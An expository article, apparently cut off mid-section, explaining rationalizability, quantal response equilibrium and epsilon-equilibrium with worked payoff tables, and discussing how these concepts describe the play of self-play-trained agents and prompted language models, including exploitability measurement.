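# Quantal response, epsilon-equilibrium and noisy rationality as descriptions of learned agents' play

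## Games, best responses and common knowledge of rationality

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several agents choose. Its standard models make the strong assumption that every player chooses an action with the highest expected payoff, and that this is common knowledge among the players. Economists have also developed weaker versions of this assumption, in which rationality is a matter of degree. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better actions more often than worse ones, and the more payoff a mistake loses, the rarer it is. In an epsilon-equilibrium, players tolerate small losses. These concepts were devised for human players, but researchers now also apply them to trained game-playing programs and language models, where it is less obvious what "rational" and "mistake" refer to.

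### A small game and its equilibria

A normal-form game has a set of players, each with a set of actions and a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of the players' actions. Each player chooses once, without seeing what the others choose. The example below comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015). Ann picks a row and Bob picks a column. The first number in each cell is Ann's payoff and the second is Bob's.

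| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| **u** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **d** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ann cannot see Bob's move, so she needs a belief about it, which is a probability for each of his actions. Suppose she gives l the probability p. Then the expected payoff is p for u and 1 − p for d. A best response is an action with the highest expected payoff given the player's belief, so Ann's best response is u if p is above one half and d if p is below it. The size of the difference doesn't matter, so a best-responding Ann plays u every time even at p = 0.51, where its expected payoff is only 0.02 higher than d's.

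A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's own actions. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, each a best response to the others. This game has three: (u, l), (d, r), and a mixed one in which both players choose each action half the time. Game theorists disagree about whether the probabilities in a mixed strategy mean that the player really randomizes or express what other players expect that player to do. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Brandenburger and Aumann, 1995) adopts the second reading. The first is easier to accept for a trained program, which typically computes a probability for each action and then draws an action at random.

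In a Nash equilibrium the players' beliefs about one another are correct, but players can also best-respond to incorrect beliefs. Ann may play u because she expects Bob to play l, while Bob plays r because he expects Ann to play d. Each move is a best response to the player's belief, but both players get nothing.

### What common knowledge of rationality implies

Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently worked out how much one can predict from players' rationality without assuming that their beliefs are correct. Bernheim assumes that players assign probabilities to their opponents' choices and maximize expected utility given those probabilities, and that it is common knowledge that they all do this. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone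 knows it, and so on without end. The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of the idea in 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*.

An action is rationalizable if it is consistent with these two premises. The rationalizable actions are those left after deleting, round by round, every action that is not a best response to any belief the player could still hold. The next game is another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, with two of Bob's payoffs changed so that the deletion takes four rounds instead of two.

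| | l | c | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **y** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **z** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 4, 0 |

1. Bob's r always pays him 0, while l pays him at least 1 whatever Ann does. No belief makes r a best response, so it goes. This step assumes only that Bob is rational.
2. Ann's z pays only if Bob plays r. It is a best response only for an Ann who gives r a probability of at least 4/11, or about 36 per cent. If she believes that Bob is rational she gives r no probability at all, and z goes.
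3. Bob's c beats l only against z. If Bob believes that Ann is rational, and believes that she believes he is rational, he has no reason to expect z. So c goes.
4. That leaves Ann facing l alone, against which x pays 3 and y pays 1. To delete y, Ann must follow the whole of Bob's reasoning in round 3. She has to believe, among other things, that Bob believes that she believes that he is rational.

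The surviving actions are x and l, which also form the game's only Nash equilibrium. Tan and Werlang (1988), in *The Bayesian Foundations of Solution Concepts of Games*, proved that, in general, a rational player whose belief in the others' rationality runs n levels deep chooses an action that survives n + 1 rounds of deletion. They also proved that any action that survives every round is optimal under some beliefs consistent with common knowledge of rationality, so this assumption rules out exactly the actions that deletion removes.

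With three or more players, which actions are consistent with common knowledge of rationality depends on whether a player may believe that the others' choices are correlated. Bernheim and Pearce required players to believe that the others choose independently, which can rule out more actions. In two-player games, allowing correlation makes no difference, as Brandenburger and Dekel (1987) point out in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*.

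In the coordination game, the deletion removes nothing. All four outcomes are rationalizable, including the two in which Ann and Bob miss each other. The players need some agreement in their beliefs to reach a Nash equilibrium, and more layers of belief in rationality do not provide it. Brandenburger and Aumann showed that, with two players, it is enough for each to know the payoffs, that the other is rational, and what the other expects. Bernheim treated the expectation that people will play a Nash equilibrium as a psychological hypothesis, plausible in some games and not in others. A prior agreement between the players can make it plausible.

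### Doubts about the assumption

Two rounds of deletion require little reasoning from the players, but the demands grow quickly with further rounds. Bernheim proved that actions justified to a large enough finite depth are close to rationalizable, but he doubted that people check their beliefs through that many levels in practice.

Level-k models drop the assumption of common knowledge of rationality and instead assume that each player reasons to a fixed depth. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, often choosing uniformly at random. A level-1 player best-responds to a level-0 player, a level-2 player best-responds to a level-1 player, and so on. In the three-by-three game, a level-1 Ann plays y and a level-2 Ann plays x.

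One can also weaken common knowledge of rationality by requiring less certainty rather than fewer levels of reasoning. Because the threshold in round 2 is 4/11, Ann can have considerable doubts about Bob and still be right to avoid z. Common p-belief allows such doubts, since it requires only belief with probability at least p at every level.

Another difficulty is that people in experiments often do not play a Nash equilibrium. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, describe the centipede game, in which two players pass a growing sum back and forth until one of them takes it. If player A takes at the first turn, A gets $4 and B gets $1. If A passes and B takes, A gets $2 and B gets $8. In every Nash equilibrium A takes at once, but in the laboratory fewer than 10 per cent did. People took more often when the potential payoffs ran to thousands of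 dollars, but still far from always.

This counts against Nash equilibrium more than against rationalizability. If B expects A to take at once, all of B's plans give B the same expected payoff, so each is a best response and none is eliminated. Passing is then a best response for an A who expects B to pass. The data don't refute rationalizability here because it predicts so little. They do suggest that people respond to incentives, but imperfectly, which is the pattern graded models try to capture.

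*Epistemic Analysis of Strategic Games with Arbitrary Strategy Sets* (Apt, 2007) extends the link between common knowledge and deletion to players who each apply their own standard of an acceptable action, provided that an action that passes when the opponents have few options still passes when they have more. The deletion procedure therefore still works with some looser standards. It cannot start with a quantal response, which gives every action some probability and so never excludes any, and a graded theory has to predict frequencies instead.

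### Payoffs and utilities

So far "payoff" has had two meanings. From here on, payoffs are the numbers written in the rules of a game or in a program's reward signal. A utility function is whatever an agent's choices maximize, if they maximize anything. Game theorists usually treat the two as the same, and the numbers in Bernheim's games are utilities by assumption. An experimenter or a programmer, however, can set only the payoffs.

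The difference matters in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Defecting gives Ann exactly 1 more than cooperating, whatever Bob does, so if her utility is her own payoff, the first round of deletion removes cooperation. Suppose instead that her utility is her own payoff plus w times Bob's. Cooperating lowers her payoff by 1 and raises Bob's by 3, whatever he does, so for any w above 1/3 the first round removes defection. An observer who sees Ann cooperate once cannot tell whether she made a mistake about her own payoff or maximized a utility function that includes Bob's.

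The deletion argument assumes that Ann treats Bob's choice as independent of her own. If she thinks he will match whatever she does, cooperating may be the better choice even if she is selfish. That belief is far-fetched for human strangers in separate rooms, but less so when both players are copies of one program.

### Two kinds of learned agent

The agents discussed here are of two kinds. One is a policy trained by self-play. A policy is a function, usually a neural network, from what the agent observes to a probability for each available action. During training, the policy plays many games against copies of itself. The training program scores each game by a fixed rule, for example +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to better scores become more probable. The finished policy can play without the scoring rule. Some systems,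 such as strong chess and Go programs, also search ahead at each move using a learned estimate of the expected score. These systems come closer to using a utility function, though they still rely on an estimate.

The other kind of learned agent is a language model prompted with a description of a game. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its developers train it on large amounts of writing and then, typically, on human ratings of its answers and on tasks with checkable solutions. To have it play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a researcher writes the payoffs into the prompt and asks for an action. The payoffs are part of the text on which the model's answer depends, but they have usually never served as its reward in training. The model may write out an expected-payoff calculation before it answers. This can improve its choice, but it does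 not show that expected payoff governs its choices elsewhere.

Neither kind of agent needs to contain a utility function that it looks up before acting, and few would count as rational if the word required this. On the behavioural reading, an agent is rational with respect to a utility function if its choices would maximize that function under some belief. This reading is not specific to machines. Tan and Werlang note that one can derive a player's utilities and probabilities from more basic axioms, as the statistician Leonard Savage did for choice under uncertainty. On that approach, a utility function summarizes choices that are consistent with one another. Whether a given agent's choices are consistent in this way is an empirical question, and there are tests for it.

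Common knowledge needs a similar reading, but here the two kinds of agent differ. Bernheim considered players who do no reasoning about each other and best-respond to the opponent's last action. He showed that in a game with finitely many actions, their choices are all rationalizable after some number of repetitions. If both players do this in the three-by-three game, starting at (z, r), play moves to (z, c), then (y, c), then (y, l), then (x, l), where it stays. Bob drops r, Ann drops z, Bob drops c and Ann drops y. This is the same order as in the deletion, although neither player has held a belief about anyone's rationality.

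Self-play might produce rationalizable behaviour in much the same way. But Bernheim's result does not carry over directly, because training shifts probabilities gradually, whereas his players switch outright to a best response. A language model given an unfamiliar payoff table has had no such history of adjustment to the game, so its predictions about its opponent have to come from the prompt and its general training.

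Exact rationality and common knowledge of it therefore need evidence for both kinds of agent. The question is whether a graded version of the assumption describes their play better. Rationalizability predicts a single outcome in the three-by-three game, so one appearance of r would contradict it, but it allows every outcome in the coordination game. A graded model assigns a probability to every outcome in both games, so a record of play can count for or against it by degrees.

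## Quantal response equilibrium

The idea of a graded best response comes from psychology. In experiments on perception, subjects judged which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. They rarely erred when one signal was much stronger, but their answers approached an even split as the difference shrank. In 1959 Duncan Luce proposed that the probability of choosing an option in such tasks is its intensity divided by the sum of all the options' intensities. Economists apply this rule with expected payoffs in place of intensities.

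The ratio rule has two drawbacks, as Goeree and colleagues explain in their 2018 primer. It breaks down when payoffs are negative, and adding the same constant to every payoff changes the probabilities. Two actions that pay 1 and 2 get probabilities of 33 and 67 per cent, but if both pay 10 more, the split is 48 to 52. That is awkward in game theory, where such a constant never changes anyone's best response. The logit rule avoids both problems by using exponentials. If action i has expected payoff πᵢ, then

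Pr(i) = exp(λπᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λπⱼ)

The precision parameter λ sets how strongly payoffs govern choice. With two actions, the log odds of choosing one over the other equal λ times the difference in their payoffs. An action whose payoff is 1 higher than the alternative's has a probability of 52 per cent at λ = 0.1, 73 per cent at λ = 1 and 95 per cent at λ = 3. Since λ multiplies payoffs, its value depends on their unit, and measuring them in cents instead of dollars divides λ by 100.

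### Where the logit rule comes from

Economists used the logit rule for individual decisions long before they applied it to games. Daniel McFadden, for example, used it in the 1970s to study how commuters choose a route. The usual justification is a random utility model, in which the chooser always takes the option with the highest value after a random shock is added to each. Suppose a player picks the action j with the highest πⱼ + εⱼ/λ. The shocks εⱼ are independent and follow the extreme-value distribution, for which the probability of a shock no greater than x is exp(−e^(−x)).

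Fix the shock to action i at x. Action i beats action j if εⱼ is no greater than x + λ(πᵢ − πⱼ), which has probability exp(−e^(−x) · e^(−λ(πᵢ−πⱼ))). Because the shocks are independent, these probabilities multiply across the other actions. Averaging over x, whose density is e^(−x) exp(−e^(−x)), gives

Pr(i) = ∫ e^(−x) exp(−S e^(−x)) dx = 1/S, where S = Σⱼ exp(λ(πⱼ − πᵢ))

and multiplying the top and bottom of 1/S by exp(λπᵢ) turns it into the logit rule. Normally distributed shocks give a similar S-shaped curve, called probit, but without such a simple formula. The choice between them is largely one of convenience.

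### The equilibrium

In a game, each action's expected payoff depends on what the other players do, and their choices are noisy too. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, defined a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) as a fixed point. A set of choice probabilities for all the players is a QRE if applying the quantal response rule to the expected payoffs they produce returns the same probabilities. The players' beliefs about one another are therefore correct, as in a Nash equilibrium, but they respond to those beliefs noisily rather than always choosing a best response.

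Every finite game has at least one QRE. The procedure just described is a continuous function from the set of mixed-strategy profiles to itself, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem.

In the three-by-three game of the previous section, whose only Nash equilibrium is (x, l), each player's noise affects the other's choices. If Ann were sure that Bob would play l, her payoffs would be 3 for x, 1 for y and 0 for z, and at λ = 1 the logit rule would give these actions probabilities of 84, 11 and 4 per cent. But Bob is noisy too, and he sometimes plays c, against which y is her best action. In the quantal response equilibrium, she therefore plays x 71 per cent of the time, y 22 per cent and z 7 per cent, while Bob plays l, c and r with probabilities of about 78, 16 and 6 per cent, even though r is not rationalizable.

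This feedback can move play far from the Nash equilibrium. Goeree and colleagues describe an experiment in which two firms choose prices between 60 and 160. The firm with the lower price sells one unit, and the other has to match that price and sells only a fraction of a unit. Each firm gains by slightly undercutting the other, so the only Nash equilibrium is a price of 60, whatever the fraction is. When the fraction was 0.2, the average price was just under 70. When it was 0.8, the average was 121. Undercutting gains little when the fraction is large, so small errors keep prices up, and high prices from one firm make high prices less costly for the other. The logit equilibrium predicts averages of 78 and 128. These predictions are more impressive than a fit to the same data would be, because the value of λ came from an earlier experiment on a different game.

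### From random play to a Nash equilibrium

At λ = 0, payoffs have no influence and every player chooses uniformly at random. As λ grows without limit, logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria. If one action's payoff is lower than another's by a fixed amount d, the odds of choosing it over the better one are e^(−λd), which shrinks to zero as λ grows, so only best responses keep any probability in the limit.

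At an intermediate value of λ, a game can have several logit equilibria. In Ann and Bob's coordination game, uniform play is the only one up to λ = 2. Above that there are three, one for each Nash equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that the logit model still selects a single Nash equilibrium in generic games, meaning all games except special cases such as those with exact ties. For small λ, the only logit equilibrium is close to uniform play. As λ gradually rises, this equilibrium follows a path, called the principal branch, that ends at one Nash equilibrium. The coordination game is an exception because its symmetry makes the path fork at λ = 2. If (u, l) paid each player 1.1 instead of 1, the path would lead to (u, l).

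The equilibrium at the end of the path need not be the one the players prefer. Suppose two people each choose an effort of 1 or 2. Each receives 1 for every unit of the lower of the two efforts and pays 0.6 for every unit of their own. There are Nash equilibria where both choose high effort and get 0.8 each, and where both choose low effort and get 0.4 each. But high effort is the better choice only if the other player chooses it with probability above 0.6, and against a player who randomizes evenly it earns 0.1 less than low effort. The path therefore bends towards low effort from the start and ends there.

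A game with only one Nash equilibrium can have several logit equilibria. *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* (2023) shows this for games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose that defecting gains a player 0.1 against a defector and 10 against a cooperator. At λ = 1, both players cooperate 16 per cent of the time in one logit equilibrium, while in another, one player cooperates 45 per cent of the time and the other about 1 per cent. The first player cooperates so often because defecting gains so little against someone who nearly always defects. The two players have the same payoffs and the same λ, so unequal cooperation does not by itself show that one of them is more rational or more generous.

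### Games played in turns

*Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1998) extended the concept to games in which players move in sequence. In an agent quantal response equilibrium, a player treats her own later moves as the moves of a separate, equally noisy agent. If every player can see all earlier moves, one can solve the game backwards from its last decision.

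Goeree and colleagues do this for a four-move centipede game, using a version of Luce's rule that raises each payoff to the power λ. At the last move, player 2 can take 320 cents or pass and get 160. With λ = 1.16, the value that best fits the data, player 2 takes with probability 0.69. At the move before, player 1 can take 160 cents. Passing gives player 1 80 cents if player 2 then takes and 640 if player 2 passes, an average of about 253, so player 1 takes with probability 0.37. Continuing backwards gives 0.27 for the second move and 0.16 for the first. The observed rates, from first move to last, were 0.07, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.75. The model reproduces the rising pattern, but its prediction for the third move is much too low.

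Agent QRE's predictions also depend on how moves are ordered and grouped. Under a common principle in game theory, two game trees that reduce to the same payoff table should lead to the same play. Agent QRE systematically violates this principle because splitting one decision into several gives a player more opportunities to err.

### Trembles and costly mistakes

Game theorists had allowed for mistakes before QRE. Reinhard Selten proposed in 1975 that a sensible equilibrium should survive small accidental deviations by the players, called trembles. Roger Myerson added in 1978 that trembles should be much rarer when they reduce a player's payoff more. Both wanted to rule out implausible Nash equilibria, so they let the trembles shrink to zero. QRE instead keeps the errors as part of its prediction.

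When experimenters first added trembles to models of actual behaviour, they often used the simplest kind, in which a player best-responds with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks an action at random. In the three-by-three game, this makes Ann equally likely to play y and z by mistake, although against l, y gives her 2 less than her best response and z gives her 3 less. A tremble model with the same overall error rate as the logit rule at λ = 1 assigns 8 per cent to each mistake, while the logit rule assigns 11 per cent to y and 4 per cent to z.

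The two models also differ in how behaviour should change with the stakes. If all Ann's payoffs double, she errs as often as before if she trembles uniformly, but under the logit rule with λ held fixed, her chance of an error against l drops from 16 to 2 per cent. That drop may be too steep, since Susan Laury and Charles Holt found in experiments on individual choice that raising payoffs from several dollars to several hundred did not make choices less noisy. The power version of Luce's rule fits such data better because it depends on the ratios of payoffs, so doubling them all leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

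### Regular quantal response equilibrium

The logit rule is one member of a large family, and some members make no sense as models of imperfect rationality. Suppose one action pays 1 and another pays 2. Add a shock to the first action's payoff that is +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, and add no shock to the second. The shock averages zero, but the worse action has the higher payoff after the shock 90 per cent of the time. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proved that any pattern of play can be a QRE if the shocks are chosen freely.

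Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, responded by placing conditions on the choice probabilities themselves. They call a quantal response function regular if it satisfies four axioms:

- Interiority: every action has positive probability.
- Continuity: the probabilities change smoothly as expected payoffs change.
- Responsiveness: if the expected payoff of an action rises and the others stay the same, its probability rises.
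- Monotonicity: an action with a higher expected payoff has a higher probability than one with a lower expected payoff.

A regular QRE is a fixed point of such functions, and one still exists by Brouwer's theorem. Logit and probit are regular, and so is any model with independent, identically distributed shocks that can take any value. The axioms also allow rules that no model of added shocks can produce, including the power rule for positive payoffs.

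Continuity and monotonicity together imply that actions with equal expected payoffs are chosen with equal probability. A player in a regular QRE who chooses one of two actions 90 per cent of the time must therefore expect a higher payoff from it, whereas a player in a mixed Nash equilibrium may be indifferent between the two.

*Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* (Friedman and Mauersberger, 2022) adds conditions for experiments in which all players come from one population. Players with the same number of actions then share one response function, which depends only on payoff differences and not on how the actions are labelled. If each player has two actions, the player with the larger payoff difference between actions must choose the better action with higher probability. The logit rule with a common λ also satisfies these conditions.

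### Three readings of one formula

The logit formula gives choice probabilities but doesn't specify how the player arrives at them. In the interpretation closest to the psychologists' experiments, the shocks are errors in how the player perceives each expected payoff, and 1/λ measures the size of these errors. The player picks the action that looks best, so the same person might choose differently when facing the same decision twice.

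The shocks may also be real differences in people's preferences, such as how altruistic they are or how willing they are to take risks. *A Statistical Theory of Equilibrium in Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1996) showed that QRE is equivalent to an equilibrium of a game with perturbed payoffs, in which each player knows her own shocks but not the others'. No player in that game makes a mistake, and her play looks random only to people who can't see her shocks.

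A second reading puts the cost in control. Random behaviour is free, and making one's choices more definite takes effort. Suppose a player picks her probabilities pⱼ to maximize

Σⱼ pⱼπⱼ + H/λ, where H = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

H is the entropy of her choice, which is highest when she chooses uniformly and zero when she always takes the same action. At the maximum, moving a little probability from action j to action k gains nothing. This requires πⱼ − (ln pⱼ)/λ to be the same for every action, so ln(pⱼ/pₖ) = λ(πⱼ − πₖ), which is the logit rule again. Friedman and Mauersberger credit this derivation to Stahl in 1990 and to Weibull and colleagues in 2007, and remark that entropy is a somewhat arbitrary choice of cost. Some training methods for game-playing programs add the same entropy term to the objective, so the second reading describes those programs almost literally.

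On the third reading, attention is costly. A player may have the payoff table in front of her and still need to work out which action pays more. Economists who study rational inattention charge her for the information she uses, measured by how closely her choice tracks the true payoffs. If each unit of information costs 1/λ, her best policy is

Pr(i) = Pᵢ exp(λπᵢ) / Σⱼ Pⱼ exp(λπⱼ)

where Pᵢ is how often she chooses action i on average over all the situations she might face. This reduces to the logit rule if the actions are equally good bets before she looks. Otherwise she leans towards whatever usually works, and two actions with equal payoffs can have unequal probabilities, which breaks the monotonicity axiom.

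Choices from a single game can't separate the first two readings, since both lead to the same formula, but the readings differ on what would change λ. If the noise is perceptual, experience with the payoffs should raise λ, while on the control reading λ rises only when precision takes less effort. To distinguish the attention reading from both, an experimenter can give the player a series of games in which one action is usually best, followed by a game in which it is not.

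### Asymmetric matching pennies

In standard matching pennies, Row wins if the two coins match and the other player wins if they differ. The version below makes one match worth more to Row. Goeree and colleagues discuss the case k = 10.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Let p be the probability of Top and q the probability of Left. Row's expected payoff is kq + (1 − q) from Top and q + 2(1 − q) from Bottom, so Top's advantage is kq − 1. Column's expected payoff is p + 2(1 − p) from Left and 2p + (1 − p) from Right, so Left's advantage is 1 − 2p.

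For k > 1 no pair of definite actions is a Nash equilibrium, since one player always wants to switch. Both players must therefore randomize, which each will do only if indifferent between their two actions. Setting the two advantages to zero gives p = 1/2 and q = 1/k, so Row's own payoff k affects only Column's play. If k rises from 2 to 8, the probability that Column plays Left falls from 1/2 to 1/8, while Row still splits evenly between Top and Bottom.

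The logit equilibrium has to satisfy two equations, in which logit(p) stands for ln(p/(1 − p)):

logit(p) = λ(kq − 1)

logit(q) = λ(1 − 2p)

p rises with q in the first equation, and q falls as p rises in the second, so the two curves cross exactly once and each λ has one logit equilibrium. The solutions for k = 8 are as follows.

| λ | Top (p) | Left (q) | Top's advantage (8q − 1) | λ × advantage |
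|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 2.46 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| 1.2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 1.43 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| ∞ | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0 | (Nash) |

We can check the row for λ = 1 by starting with its value for Row's probability of Top, 0.843. Column's expected payoff is then 1.843 from Right and 1.157 from Left. The difference of 0.686 makes Column about half as likely to play Left as Right, so q, the probability of Left, is 0.335. At that q, Row's expected payoff is 3.34 from Top and 1.67 from Bottom, and the difference of 1.68 gives a probability of Top of 0.843, the value we started with.

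Starting from a guess and substituting repeatedly finds the solution here at λ = 1. At λ = 3, each substitution makes a small error in p almost four times as large and reverses its sign, so the guesses move away from the solution. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, warns against this method and instead uses Gambit, a program for computing equilibria, to follow the principal branch upwards from λ = 0.

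#### The own-payoff effect

At λ = 1, raising k from 2 to 4 and then to 8 raises the probability of Top from 0.50 to 0.66 and then to 0.84. This own-payoff effect also appears in laboratory experiments, where people choose Top more than half the time when it carries the large prize. The effect must occur because Column has to play Left less often than Right, or Top would be far too attractive to Row. A quantal responder plays Left less often only if Left has the lower expected payoff, which requires Row to play Top more than half the time.

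Goeree and colleagues proved in their 2005 paper that, for a game of the same structure, the effect holds in every regular QRE, not just the logit form. Suppose k rose and Row did not play Top more often. Column would then have no reason to play Left less, so Top's advantage kq − 1 would be larger than before. By responsiveness, Row would then play Top more often, which contradicts the assumption.

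Small uniform trembles do not have this consequence. Suppose each player picks at random with probability ε and otherwise best-responds. With k = 8 and ε below 1/4, the players can adjust their deliberate choices to cancel out the trembles, so the overall frequencies remain exactly those of the Nash equilibrium. Once ε passes 1/4, Column's trembles alone produce Left more than one time in eight. Row then strictly prefers Top, and the frequency of Top jumps from 0.50 to almost 0.88.

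#### Why Top has a ceiling

As λ increases, Row responds more sharply to Top's advantage. But Column has the same λ and responds more sharply to Row's leaning towards Top, so Column plays Left less often and the advantage shrinks. The log-odds of Top, shown in the last column of the table, equal λ times the advantage. They rise at first because λ grows proportionally faster than the advantage shrinks, and later fall because the advantage shrinks proportionally faster than λ grows.

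The turning point follows from differentiating the two logit equations with respect to λ and setting the change in p to zero. This gives

kq − 1 = kq(1 − q) ln((1 − q)/q)

With k = 8, the solution is q ≈ 0.30, which corresponds to λ ≈ 1.21 and p ≈ 0.847, the highest probability of Top at any λ. For large λ, p is close to 1/2 + ln(k − 1)/(2λ), so it returns slowly to the Nash prediction of 1/2. At λ = 30, Row still plays Top about 53 per cent of the time.

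The ceiling depends on giving both players the same λ. If Column chose at random and only Row were precise, Top's advantage would stay at 3, and Row would nearly always play Top. Goeree and colleagues showed that, in their version of the game, separate error rates for the two players are enough to reach every outcome the regularity axioms permit. With k = 8, these outcomes have p between 1/2 and 1 and q between 1/8 and 1/2, which covers 19 per cent of all possible pairs of p and q.

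Friedman and Mauersberger's conditions cut this to 11 per cent, in two regions that touch only at p = 0.8, q = 0.2. Any path of equilibria that meets their conditions and runs from uniform play to the Nash equilibrium must pass through that point, and the logit path does so at λ ≈ 2.31. Some of the remaining pairs have p well above 0.85, so the ceiling also depends on the logit form. No logit equilibrium with a common λ has Row playing Top 95 per cent of the time and Column playing Left 30 per cent of the time, but one with a λ of about 2.1 for Row and 0.94 for Column does.

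## Epsilon-equilibrium and approximate common knowledge

A set of strategies is an ε-equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε by deviating while the others keep their strategies. At ε = 0 this is a Nash equilibrium. Epsilon-equilibrium only limits how much payoff a player can lose through mistakes, while quantal response equilibrium includes a theory of errors that specifies how often a player makes each mistake.

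Roy Radner used the concept in 1980 to study collusion between firms in a market that lasts a long but finite time. The Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, played 100 times, works similarly. If both players cooperate until someone defects, and defect from then on, the best deviation is to defect in the last round, when no punishment can follow. This gains 1 over the whole game, or 0.01 per round. In every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game both players defect throughout, but players who ignore an average gain of 0.01 can cooperate for all 100 rounds.

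The definition limits a player's average loss, so it allows large mistakes if they are rare. In the three-by-three game, suppose Bob plays l while Ann plays x 90 per cent of the time and z 10 per cent. Against l, Ann's payoff from z is 3 lower than from x, so she loses 0.3 on average and the pair is an ε-equilibrium at ε = 0.3. A well-supported ε-equilibrium is stricter, since every action a player uses must have a payoff within ε of the best response's. Ann's strategy meets this standard only if ε is at least 3. A logit response gives every action some probability, so it meets the stricter standard only when ε is at least the loss from the worst available action.

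### Exploitability

One can measure ε instead of choosing it in advance. Exploitability, also called NashConv, is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response against the others' current strategies. (Some researchers divide the sum by the number of players.) If exploitability is ε, the strategies form an ε-equilibrium. In the logit equilibrium of asymmetric matching pennies with k = 8 and λ = 1, Row could gain 0.26 by never playing Bottom and Column could gain 0.23 by never playing Left, so exploitability is 0.49.

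To measure a trained agent's exploitability, a researcher freezes its policy and looks for the strategy that earns the most against it. Freezing the policy turns the game into a single-agent decision problem. Garrido-Merchán (2026) stresses in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that treating other agents as part of the environment is correct when their policies are fixed but not while they are still learning.

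In a small card game, a program can compute an exact best response to the frozen policy. It works backwards through the game tree and picks the best action at each decision, weighting the opponent's possible hands by how likely the frozen policy is to have reached that point with each of them. The best response must choose the same action in all situations that the player using it cannot tell apart.

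Large games have too many situations to compute an exact best response to a frozen agent, so researchers train a second agent, the attacker, to beat it. The attacker's winnings give only a lower bound on what a best response would earn, since a better attacker might win more. One way to get an upper bound is to let the attacker see the hidden cards. Extra information can't reduce what a best response earns, but the bound may be far too high.

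Exploitability is most informative in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. If a pair of strategies has exploitability ε in such a game, each strategy earns at least the game's value (what optimal play guarantees) minus ε against any opponent. This guarantee does not extend to other games, because a deviation that barely benefits the player who makes it may greatly reduce the other player's payoff.

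### How much a logit response can lose

A logit equilibrium is always an ε-equilibrium for some ε that depends on λ. The proof uses the result from the previous section that a logit response maximizes expected payoff plus H/λ, where H is the entropy of the player's choice. Let p be the logit response and let π* be the payoff of the best action. Always playing the best action has zero entropy, so it scores π* on this objective. The logit response must score at least as much:

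Σⱼ pⱼπⱼ + H(p)/λ ≥ π*

Rearranging gives

π* − Σⱼ pⱼπⱼ ≤ H(p)/λ ≤ ln(n)/λ

where n is the number of actions. The last step holds because entropy is highest for a uniform choice, where it equals ln n. Each player in a logit equilibrium therefore loses at most ln(n)/λ. In the matching pennies example the limit is 0.69 per player, well above the actual losses of 0.26 and 0.23.

A player may deliberately accept some noise, since the resulting loss shrinks as λ grows. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) model a person who consults several AI systems, none fully aligned with her interests, then picks an action by quantal response. They prove that, under certain conditions on the systems' objectives and on what she can learn from them, she does nearly as well in every equilibrium among the providers as she would with a perfectly aligned system. They suggest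 reading her quantal response either as bounded rationality or as a rule that a strategic user commits to.

The converse of the bound does not hold: an ε-equilibrium need not be a QRE. If one action pays 1 and another pays 1.05, a player who always takes the first loses 0.05, which is allowed at ε = 0.1. But a logit response gives the first action at most half the probability for any λ, and monotonicity rules out this play in every regular QRE by requiring the better action to be played more often. Requiring a well-supported ε-equilibrium doesn't exclude it, since the only action the player uses is within ε of the best.

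### The Traveler's Dilemma

Kaushik Basu's Traveler's Dilemma (1994) clearly separates the three concepts. An airline loses identical items belonging to two travellers and asks each to claim a whole number from 2 to 100. If the claims match, the airline pays both travellers that amount. Otherwise, it pays the lower claim plus a reward R to the traveller who claimed less, and the lower claim minus R to the other.

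When R = 2, a claim of 99 earns 101 against a claim of 100, while a claim of 100 earns only 100. If a traveller is certain that the other will claim less than 100, matching the highest claim she thinks possible is better than claiming 100. So 100 is never a best response. Once 100 is removed, the same argument rules out 99, then 98, and so on. Every claim below 100 is a best response to the claim one higher, so each round removes only one claim, and only 2 is left after 98 rounds. The argument works for any R above 1, so 2 is the only rationalizable claim whether the penalty is 2 or 50.

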